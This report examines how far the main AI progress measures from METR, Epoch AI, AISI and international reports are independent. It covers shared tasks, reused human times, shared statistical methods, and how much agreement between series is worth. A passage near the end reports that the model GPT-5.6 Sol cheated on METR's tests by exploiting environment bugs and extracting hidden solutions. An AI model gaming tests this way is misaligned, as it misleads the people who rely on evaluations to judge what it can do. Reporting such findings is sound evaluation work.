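# How independent are the main measures of AI progress? Shared tasks and reused data at METR, Epoch AI, government institutes and international reports

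## When agreement between measurements counts as evidence

Several organisations measure how quickly artificial intelligence is improving by testing successive models and plotting the results on a single scale over time. Such a set of measurements is a *capability series*. Governments, journalists and forecasters use these series to judge what AI systems can do now and what they may be able to do in a year or two. Agreement between series is weaker evidence when their publishers use the same tests, the same method or each other's results, as some do. Readers still tend to take each series as confirmation of the others when several point the same way.

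### The publishers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Its best-known series plots *time horizons*. *Human time* is how long a skilled person needs for a task, and a model's time horizon is the human time of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on work that takes a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the AI is typically several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The *doubling time* is how long the time horizon of the best models takes to double, which METR first put at about seven months. For a long time, METR's tasks came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In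 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Epoch AI, a research group, collects AI models' results on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, using a statistical fit that also estimates how hard each benchmark is. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. The ECI relies partly on other people's measurements, because Epoch runs some benchmarks itself but takes other scores from leaderboards and developers' own reports.

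The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks success on cybersecurity tasks, on software tasks that test autonomy, and on chemistry and biology questions, where it compares models with human experts who have PhDs. One chart uses METR's measure, the length of task that models complete half the time. For cyber tasks, that length doubled roughly every eight months.

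*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) synthesises existing evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings, so its capability trends come from other bodies' series. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content. The UK Government commissioned the Report, and its secretariat sits inside AISI, as IISD notes. This is an organisational tie between two of the four publishers, but not in itself a reason to think that any number is wrong.

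### Separate chances to be wrong

Agreement between measurements is persuasive when they would all be wrong in the same way only by coincidence. If METR and AISI both misjudged a doubling time for unrelated reasons, their errors could differ in direction or size, so their estimates would probably differ unless both were near the truth. But if the same flaw affected both estimates, a reader should expect them to match closely whether or not they were right.

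*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, a 2026 paper on combining evidence about AI consciousness, borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and checks it by buying another copy of the same newspaper. The paper points out that two newspapers relying on one wire report would give him better evidence than two copies of one newspaper. They would still give him weaker evidence than two separate investigations. Most cases in AI measurement resemble the two newspapers with a shared wire report, because the measurements are only partly independent.

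Climate scientists have argued about this for longer. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, searched six leading climate journals and found 118 articles since 1990 that drew confidence from agreement between climate models. They found very little work on whether the models were independent, despite many reasons to doubt it. They wrote that nobody should be surprised when very similar microscopes give similar views of the same slide, and concluded that "agreement without independence is not confirmatory". That is slightly too strong as a general rule, since partly independent sources still confirm each other to some extent, which is calculated further down.

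### Correlated results and correlated errors

A correlation between two series does not necessarily mean that they are dependent. Each measurement is the true value plus an error. If AI models really are improving, any two good series will rise together and correlate strongly, which does not weaken the evidence. Growth over time also makes correlations between benchmarks hard to interpret. The evidence is weaker when the errors are correlated.

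Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, give a precise test. Call the truth S and two pieces of evidence A and B. The evidence is independent, given the truth, if

$$p(A \mid B, S) = p(A \mid S)$$

Two measurements, A and B, are independent if someone who already knew the truth could not predict A any better after learning B. Suppose the true doubling time for AI is six months and METR's estimate is four. If learning METR's estimate would give someone who knew the true figure a reason to expect AISI's estimate to be too short as well, the errors are correlated and the two estimates are not independent.

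Leaving out the condition "given the truth" can badly overstate how dependent measurements are on each other. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examines language models that judge the same responses several times. An accurate judge accepts a correct response nearly every time and rejects an incorrect one nearly every time, so its repeated verdicts look almost perfectly correlated when correct and incorrect responses are pooled. Two reasoning models in the paper at first seemed to have far more correlated judgments than the others, but the difference disappeared once the calculation treated correct and incorrect responses separately. Annan and Hargreaves object on similar grounds to giving less weight to climate models with similar outputs, since this penalises models that agree because they are all accurate.

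Nobody knows the true values for AI progress, so nobody can compute the errors in its measures directly. A more sophisticated analysis of the agreement between measures does not solve this problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) concerns agreement among AI models' answers and argues that it shows dependence only relative to an assumption about how independent models would behave. The paper includes a proof that, for any pattern of joint yes-or-no answers, some set of hidden factors makes the answers look independent once those factors are fixed. A more practical approach is to trace how each publisher produced its numbers and look for *shared inputs*, meaning anything common to two sets of numbers that could have put the same error into both.

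### What two series can share

Shared inputs fall into six kinds, and they differ a good deal in the errors they can carry from one series to another. (A *task suite* is the fixed collection of tasks on which a series tests its models.)

| Shared input | Example | Errors it can pass on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Epoch's maths and software indices reuse benchmarks from the general ECI | Faulty marking, developers' tuning to the test, tasks unlike real work |
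| Human times | METR's 2025 and 2026 task suites keep the same human times for most of the tasks they have in common | Horizons that are all too long or all too short |
| Statistical method | AISI applies METR's method to its own cyber tasks | A wrong assumption about how difficulty rises with task length |
| Tested models | METR and Epoch both score GPT-5 | None, if the question is about GPT-5 |
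| Testing software | METR now runs its tests on Inspect, which AISI built | Scores that are too low because the set-up hampers a model |
| Republished data | AISI takes its estimate of the gap between open and closed models from external data | Every error in the original |

METR's revision of its task suite gives some idea of how much the choice of tasks matters. METR (2026) removed 15 of its 170 tasks and added 73, so 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite, about two thirds, came from the old one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 still fell from 165 days to 131, though the models in the two fits also differed slightly. METR noted that the new figure lies within the old confidence interval, but that this is less reassuring than it sounds. The interval describes how much the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two suites overlap heavily.

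Errors in human times, by contrast, can shift METR's time horizons a lot while barely changing how fast they grow. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to test the effect of uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles too, and the rate of growth stays the same. So two series that use the same human times could both be far off on the length of task AI can do and still show the correct growth rate. The exception would be an error that changes with difficulty.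 METR might have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, for instance, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

A shared method is harder to notice than shared tasks, because the measures can use entirely different tasks. METR's calculation assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The AISI cyber series climbed from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, and much of that climb lies in the same range. If difficulty also rises slowly there for AISI's tasks, both series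 could show a burst of growth that comes more from the scale than from better models. Fithian studied only METR's tasks, so this is a possibility that still needs to be checked.

Testing software seems to matter less. When METR moved from its own Vivaria system to Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. On the new task suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in one system and 119 in the other. METR attributes only a small part of its revised estimates to the switch.

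Measures that test the same models can still give independent evidence about those models, just as two doctors can independently examine the same patient. The overlap matters when the results are used to answer a wider question, such as how useful AI has become outside tests. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are. A model trained this way could raise several measures at once.

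Republished data add nothing to the original. A *recomputed figure*, which one body calculates from data another body collected, falls between republished data and an independent measurement, and is easy to misread. Fithian's horizons, for example, can correct a mistake in METR's method, but they keep any mistake in METR's tasks or human times. Conversions between series are also recomputed figures. When the ECI was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, and commentators have used the relation between the two scales to turn ECI scores into horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such converted horizons with data on AI use inside companies and finds them 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure, at 80% success. The converted horizons are not METR measurements. They are calculated from the ECI, so they rise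 whenever it rises and cannot confirm it.

### How many estimates several series are worth

Statisticians have a standard way to express what dependence costs. Take *k* estimates of the same quantity, all with the same error variance, where the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The *effective number of estimates* is the number of fully independent estimates that would be just as informative:

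$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance *s*², the average of *k* independent estimates has variance *s*²/*k*. Errors with correlation *r* cancel less well, and the variance becomes *s*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Setting this equal to *s*²/*m*, the variance for *m* independent estimates, and solving for *m* gives the effective number. Five measurements with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.8 independent ones. *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method* (Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2009) derives the formula for repeated measurements within a group, such as patients in one clinical trial.

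Suppose the errors in four capability series have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, an illustrative value that nobody has measured. The effective number of independent series is then 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) = 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4. Averaging the four series would cut the typical error of a single series by about 16%, compared with 50% if their errors were independent.

Adding more series of the same kind hardly helps. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 when *r* is 0.6. Even a hundred such series would be less informative than two independent ones, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called upper bounds of this sort "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. One series with new tasks, new human times and a different method could easily be more informative than ten that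 reuse the old tasks, times and method.

The formula assumes that all pairs of series are equally dependent, which is rarely true. It also applies to an average of estimates, and correlation can have the opposite effect on a comparison. Faes and colleagues show that when the same subject is measured before and after a treatment, a positive correlation makes the estimate of the *change* more precise, because the common error cancels out. For the same reason, a uniform error in human times does not affect METR's doubling times. This cancellation does not remove an error that two publishers' estimates of the doubling time have in common.

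Annan and Hargreaves warn against taking effective numbers too literally. Other researchers had calculated that one collection of climate models contained eight "effectively independent" members. If that were right in the full statistical sense, the chance of all eight falling on the same side of the truth would be only 1 in 128, and the range of the models would be a 99% confidence interval for the real climate. Annan and Hargreaves found this hard to believe, given the limitations all climate models share. An effective number of 1.4 is likewise best read as a rough indication that four series are worth much closer to one independent series than to four.

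### Copying

Republished results need a slightly different calculation, because the question is often whether a claim is true. Suppose a research group investigates a claim and reports it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Its report then favours the claim by 4 to 1. A newspaper with the same reliability publishes the claim too. If the newspaper did its own investigation, the two ratios multiply, and together the reports favour the claim by 16 to 1. Annan and Hargreaves stress that the ratios can be multiplied only when the sources are independent given whether the claim is true.

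Suppose instead that the newspaper copies the research group half the time. If the claim is true, the probability that both report it is 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12. Together, the two reports multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.72 / 0.12 = 6. The newspaper's report contributes a factor of 1.5, compared with 4 if it had investigated independently. A reader who began with even odds should consider the claim 80% likely after the research group's report and about 86% likely after both, compared with 94% if the two reports were independent.

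The odds of 6 to 1 are an average over two situations that the reader cannot tell apart. A reader who learns which one is true can raise the odds to 16 to 1 if the newspaper did its own work, but has to go back to 4 to 1 if it copied. If it copied, citing the newspaper as support for the research group would be *circular sourcing*, which means presenting a result as confirmation of the claim it was derived from.

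## METR's time horizons and the tasks behind them

METR calculates a time horizon using a set of tasks, figures for how long each task takes a human, and a formula that converts a model's successes and failures into a length of time. Other researchers have reused all three, so a mistake in any of them can affect work that METR had no part in.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon using a suite of 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR collection that covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. HCAST tasks take people from a minute to 30 hours. One short task is to look up a fact on Wikipedia, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.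 Another METR collection, RE-Bench, supplied seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. One is to repair a language model whose internal representations of words are in the wrong order.

The remaining 66 tasks, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), take between 1 and 30 seconds. A typical one is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote them because the other tasks are too hard for models from before 2023. METR's Megan Kinniment, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), said that extrapolating an early, HCAST-only version of the chart by just 12 months gave horizons anywhere between 30 minutes and two years. The SWAA tasks extended the record from about two years of models to six.

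A program scores every task, so the tasks exclude most work that depends on somebody's judgment of quality. To see whether this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a scarce resource. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier half and the less messy half.

METR obtained most of its human times by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Leaving out the failures makes human times too short, particularly for long tasks, where often more than half the attempts failed. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%.

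METR handled the other two collections differently. Its employees timed the SWAA tasks in a separate web app, because the usual set-up adds several seconds and some of these tasks take less than two. For RE-Bench, METR fixed the time at eight hours and measured the score instead, so a model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

These times also depend on who does the work. METR gave about five real problems from its own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. A two-hour horizon therefore describes work that takes a capable newcomer two hours but might take someone who knows the project only ten or twenty minutes.

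### Reading a horizon off the curve

METR has each model attempt every task several times, originally about eight and now six, and then fits a curve to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2(t)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds and *t* is the human time in minutes. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. METR fits *a* and *b* separately for each model: *b* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and for a given *b*, a larger *a* means a more capable model. At a success rate of 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is

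$$t_{50} = 2^{a/b}$$

A hypothetical model with *a* = 3.6 and *b* = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2 to the power of 6, or 64 minutes. The curve gives it a 65% chance of success on tasks of 32 minutes, 35% on tasks of 128 minutes and about 15% on tasks of eight hours. At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 1.39. So log₂(*t*) = (3.6 − 1.39) / 0.6 = 3.7, and *t* is about 13 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with the ratios of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found for real models.

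A successor with *a* = 4.2 and the same *b* would have a horizon of 128 minutes, double its predecessor's. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time.

The points on this chart are not independent. Kwa and colleagues explain that tasks of the same length for humans differ widely in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to choose easy one-hour tasks, every model with a horizon near an hour would look more capable than it is. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. A dozen points close to the line are also much weaker evidence than a dozen separate studies.

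### How much rests on estimates

In the original suite, METR had human baselines for 148 tasks and used its researchers' estimates for 21. The January 2026 suite, version 1.1, relies much more on estimates. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who reanalyzed METR's data, put the share of tasks without usable timings at 29%, or about 66 of 228. The counts of 21 and 66 may not use quite the same criteria.

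Most of the longest tasks have estimated times. In version 1.0, METR had measured times for 6 of the 14 tasks that take eight hours or more. In version 1.1, it had them for only 5 of 31. Among the shorter tasks, about one in five has an estimated time.

The estimates draw on similar tasks and less formal trial runs, and abstractapplic has described how one estimate was made. He wrote a task for HCAST that none of METR's contractors managed to complete. METR's main evidence for the task's length was the hours reported by a tester he had recruited, and METR paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. He says they reported honestly, but he doesn't trust the result. METR's data lists the easy version of his task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

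He then removed all the estimated tasks from METR's 2025 analysis, and the trend hardly changed. One of his explanations is that most of these tasks were so hard that AI models always failed them. When models always fail a task, the curve barely depends on whether the task takes 10 hours or 18.

This was reassuring in 2025, but models have since reached tasks of that length. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally, partly because the human times for so many of the long tasks are guesses. The time horizons that attract the most attention are now in the range where METR has measured the fewest human times.

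### How an error in human times spreads

Under this formula, a uniform error in human times doesn't change the doubling time. If every *t* doubles, the fitted *a* rises by exactly *b* for every model, so every time horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

An error that grows with task length does affect the doubling time. Suppose the logarithm of every human time, in minutes, is 10% too large. A one-minute task keeps its correct time, but METR would record an eight-hour task as taking 15 hours. Two models released a year apart, with true horizons of 64 and 256 minutes, would appear to have horizons of 97 and 446 minutes. The measured doubling time would be 166 days instead of about 183. Even this large error on long tasks changes the growth rate only modestly, because the chart is logarithmic.

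Errors in human time estimates could cause larger distortions. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with time estimates from OpenAI's annotators. For 2024 models they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks. They suspect that the annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which would make weaker models' horizons too short and progress look too fast. Any similar errors in METR's human times would carry over to work that reuses them.

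### A new suite made mostly of old tasks

About two thirds of the tasks in version 1.1 were also in version 1.0, and the new ones all come from HCAST. METR revised 53 of the shared tasks but changed the human time of only 26, so 129 tasks, more than half of the new suite, have the same human times as before.

Despite this overlap, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Horizons therefore grew about 4.6-fold a year since 2023 on the old suite and 6.9-fold on the new one. Since 2024, they grew about 10-fold a year on the old suite and 17-fold on the new one.

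The line became steeper because the estimates for early models fell and those for recent models rose. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and that for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%.

A rough calculation shows why METR warned against taking much comfort from its confidence intervals. For the doubling time since 2023, the intervals run from 129 to 211 days on the old suite and from 107 to 161 on the new one. If these are 95% intervals, the standard errors are about 21 and 14 days. If the two suites were unrelated, chance alone would typically separate their estimates by about 25 days, so a gap of 34 days would be unremarkable.

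But these suites share 155 tasks. If a doubling time behaves roughly like an average over tasks, the two estimates should have a correlation of about 0.79 (155 divided by the square root of 170 × 228), and the typical gap between them shrinks to about 13 days. This calculation is crude, and the revised tasks and the different selection of models would both widen the gap somewhat. Even so, a gap of 34 days looks like more than chance. It fits METR's explanation that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

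Over the whole period since 2019, the two versions give almost exactly the same doubling time, about 196 days. This agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, because METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their old horizons in both calculations. The earliest points on the two lines are therefore identical, and they strongly influence the slope.

### The switch to AISI's software

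METR's comparison of its old testing software, Vivaria, with AISI's Inspect covered five models on the old suite and three on the new one. These are METR's 50% horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
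| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

On the old suite, three horizons fell and two rose. Random variation between runs would produce a mix like this, but there was also some sign of a real effect, as GPT-4o and o3, both from OpenAI, scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR thinks these models were somewhat sensitive to how the software prompts them and gives them tools. On the new suite, the differences almost vanish.

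So METR's use of Inspect is little reason to doubt that its results are independent of AISI's. But the comparison can only detect differences between the two systems. If both limit models' performance in the same way, the horizons would match and still be too short.

### Whether human time tracks difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's straight-line assumption by replacing log₂(*t*) in the formula with a flexible curve, *f*(log₂ *t*), which must rise but can be steep in some places and flat in others. All the AIs share the same curve. In a more elaborate version, they also estimated each task's difficulty from the results using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together.

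To test these models, they divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted results in the fifth. Both versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures.

Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of people at work and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Human times in this range may reflect the instructions as much as the problem, which might help explain why the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

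The correction mainly affects six models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons METR puts between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the curves nearly coincide.

This may also explain some of the apparent acceleration between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's suite. The horizon of the later of the two GPT-4 models dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Both values are in the flat range, where horizons are least meaningful and a small change in success rates can move them a long way.

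Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' abilities without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, these matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore represent the models' abilities well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relation between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are could change again on tasks longer than those in the current suite.

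Nguyen and Fithian used METR's record of successes and failures and its human times, including the estimated ones. They ran no models and timed no people, so their paper is not a second measurement of AI progress. It gives strong evidence about METR's statistical assumptions but none about whether the tasks resemble real work or the human times are right.

### The same method in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares METR's trend with progress in other kinds of work. Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng ran almost no new tests for it. They combined published results for AI models on existing benchmarks with whatever evidence they had on human times.

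| Benchmark | Results for AI models | Human times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's own suite | METR | METR |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Epoch AI | OpenAI's annotators |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Epoch AI | Experts who worked on the benchmark |
| Mock AIME (school maths contest) | Epoch AI | Kwa's estimate, based on the length of the exam |
| MATH (contest problems) | Public leaderboard | Kwa, who timed himself |
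| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | Public leaderboard | Kwa's memory of practising for job interviews |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Public leaderboard | Length of demonstrations in the OSWorld paper |
| WebArena (using websites) | Public leaderboard | Published recordings |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Public leaderboard | Length of the video |
| RLBench (robot tasks) | Public leaderboard | Length of demonstrations |
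| Tesla's self-driving software | Drivers' reports, collected by a tracking site | Distance divided by an assumed speed |

The science, maths and programming benchmarks had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. METR's suite was in the middle of this group. Horizons for using computers and websites were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's software grew much more slowly, doubling in about 20 months. On the video questions, length predicted difficulty so poorly that METR considered a time horizon inappropriate.

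This is better evidence than another analysis of METR's own suite. The tasks and results are both new, so the similar growth rates make it less likely that METR's trend is peculiar to HCAST. The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are weaker. For three of the benchmarks, they are based on the experience of one person, who is also the lead author of the original study. On MATH, for example, he worked through 28 questions and got 24 right.

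The study also borrowed a value for *b* from METR's suite. Some leaderboards, such as OSWorld's, give only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to estimate both *a* and *b*. In those cases, METR assumed that *b* is about 0.6, the average for its own tasks. It tested this shortcut on LiveCodeBench, where it had enough data to estimate *b* properly. The real value was much higher than 0.6, and the shortcut exaggerated how fast the horizon was growing. On METR's own suite, the shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of the original ones.

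METR's study uses Epoch AI's results for three of the benchmarks. Epoch itself runs some of the benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the same measurements could appear in both the study and the index.

### Reuse outside METR

METR publishes its test results and human completion times but withholds most HCAST tasks to keep them out of training data. Outsiders can easily reanalyse the results, but repeating the tests is harder. Epoch AI uses METR's results as an input to the ECI, and AISI has recalculated METR's data for open models and applied METR's method to its own cyber tasks. Developers can also have METR test their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but the resulting horizon is still METR's measurement, whoever publishes it.

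*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026), from the Quebec AI institute Mila, is an example of how reusing data can look like confirmation. The researchers aimed to estimate how long tasks take humans without timing anyone. They pooled METR's results on the original 170 tasks with results on four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, GDPval and Cybench. They estimated the difficulty of every task using item response theory. Then they fitted a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, using only METR's tasks, and used it to estimate human times for all the other tasks. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time.

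They found a doubling time of about six months and wrote that they had independently reproduced METR's exponential trend. The reproduction is only partly independent. Their measurements on the other benchmarks are new evidence that models are getting better at harder tasks, but the conversion from difficulty to minutes comes from METR. If the logarithms of METR's human times were all 10% too large, their trend line would be 10% steeper and their doubling time would be too short by the same proportion as METR's, so the two results would agree just as well. Their comparison with the annotated times in SWE-bench Verified, which METR did not produce, is a better test of the time scale, and they report that their predictions align well with those times.

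Any advantage that models get from having seen METR's tasks also carries over to work that reuses its results. In the discussion of abstractapplic's post, Kwa sorted 91 HCAST tasks by how public they were. Only 32 were fully private, and 35 had solutions publicly available online. Using only the private HCAST tasks and SWAA, he got a doubling time of roughly eight months, close to the original seven but with much larger error bars. These results show no sign that memorisation created the trend, but they can't rule out a moderate effect.

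METR shares some tools and tasks with other organisations by design. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR built the benchmark MirrorCode with Epoch AI. Models have to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and current models can do this for programs that would take a person weeks. If METR and Epoch each published MirrorCode results, both sets of results would come from the same tasks. METR has also released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. Judging by the comparison of Vivaria and Inspect, sharing software is probably a smaller concern than sharing tasks.

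### METR's results since May 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was the last model METR added to the version 1.1 chart, on 8 May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

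Later that month METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the dangers of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. To assess capabilities, METR used four of its own benchmarks and two others, harder open-ended challenges, and information from the companies.

In June, METR (2026) tried version 1.1 on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested, by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. They differ by a factor of about 24, ten times the 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for a systematic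 error in human times. Any organisation that reuses METR's results for recent models therefore also adopts its decisions about what counts as cheating.

METR published two further pieces on capabilities in November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The other piece, the update by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the time horizon to much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

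That is about 110 days, which falls between the 89 and 131 days METR found for its two periods with version 1.1. How strongly this supports the earlier figures depends on how many of the old tasks and human times METR kept. The added tasks also raise the familiar timing problem, since their lengths are estimates.

The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, a bigger departure from the earlier suites. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Results like these can conflict with the time horizons in a way that results from a larger set of automatically scored tasks might not.

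## How METR's results entered Epoch's capability index

Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in autumn 2025. Replying to comments on the launch, it wrote that the index did not use METR's benchmarks but that it might add them later. It has since added them, so anyone who now compares the ECI with METR's results is partly comparing METR's data with itself. How much this affects the comparison depends on how the index combines its inputs.

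### From many scores to one number

Epoch starts with a table of AI models and benchmarks in which most cells are empty, because few models have taken most of the tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that Epoch fits to this table:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here *m* is a model and *b* is a benchmark. *C*ₘ is the model's capability, which is its ECI, and *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α_b is how quickly scores on the benchmark rise as models become more capable. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

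Two benchmarks of the same difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore good at separating models with an ECI near 145 but provides little information about models far above or below that level.

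Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Epoch estimates them all together. This works because some models were tested on several of the same benchmarks. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 73% on X and 50% on Y. By the formula, the model is 10 points above X's difficulty and level with Y's, so Y is 10 points harder than X. A second model was tested only on Y and scored 73%. It must be 10 points above Y and therefore 20 above X, so it should score about 88% on X. The real table contains many such links, which don't agree perfectly, so Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the scores.

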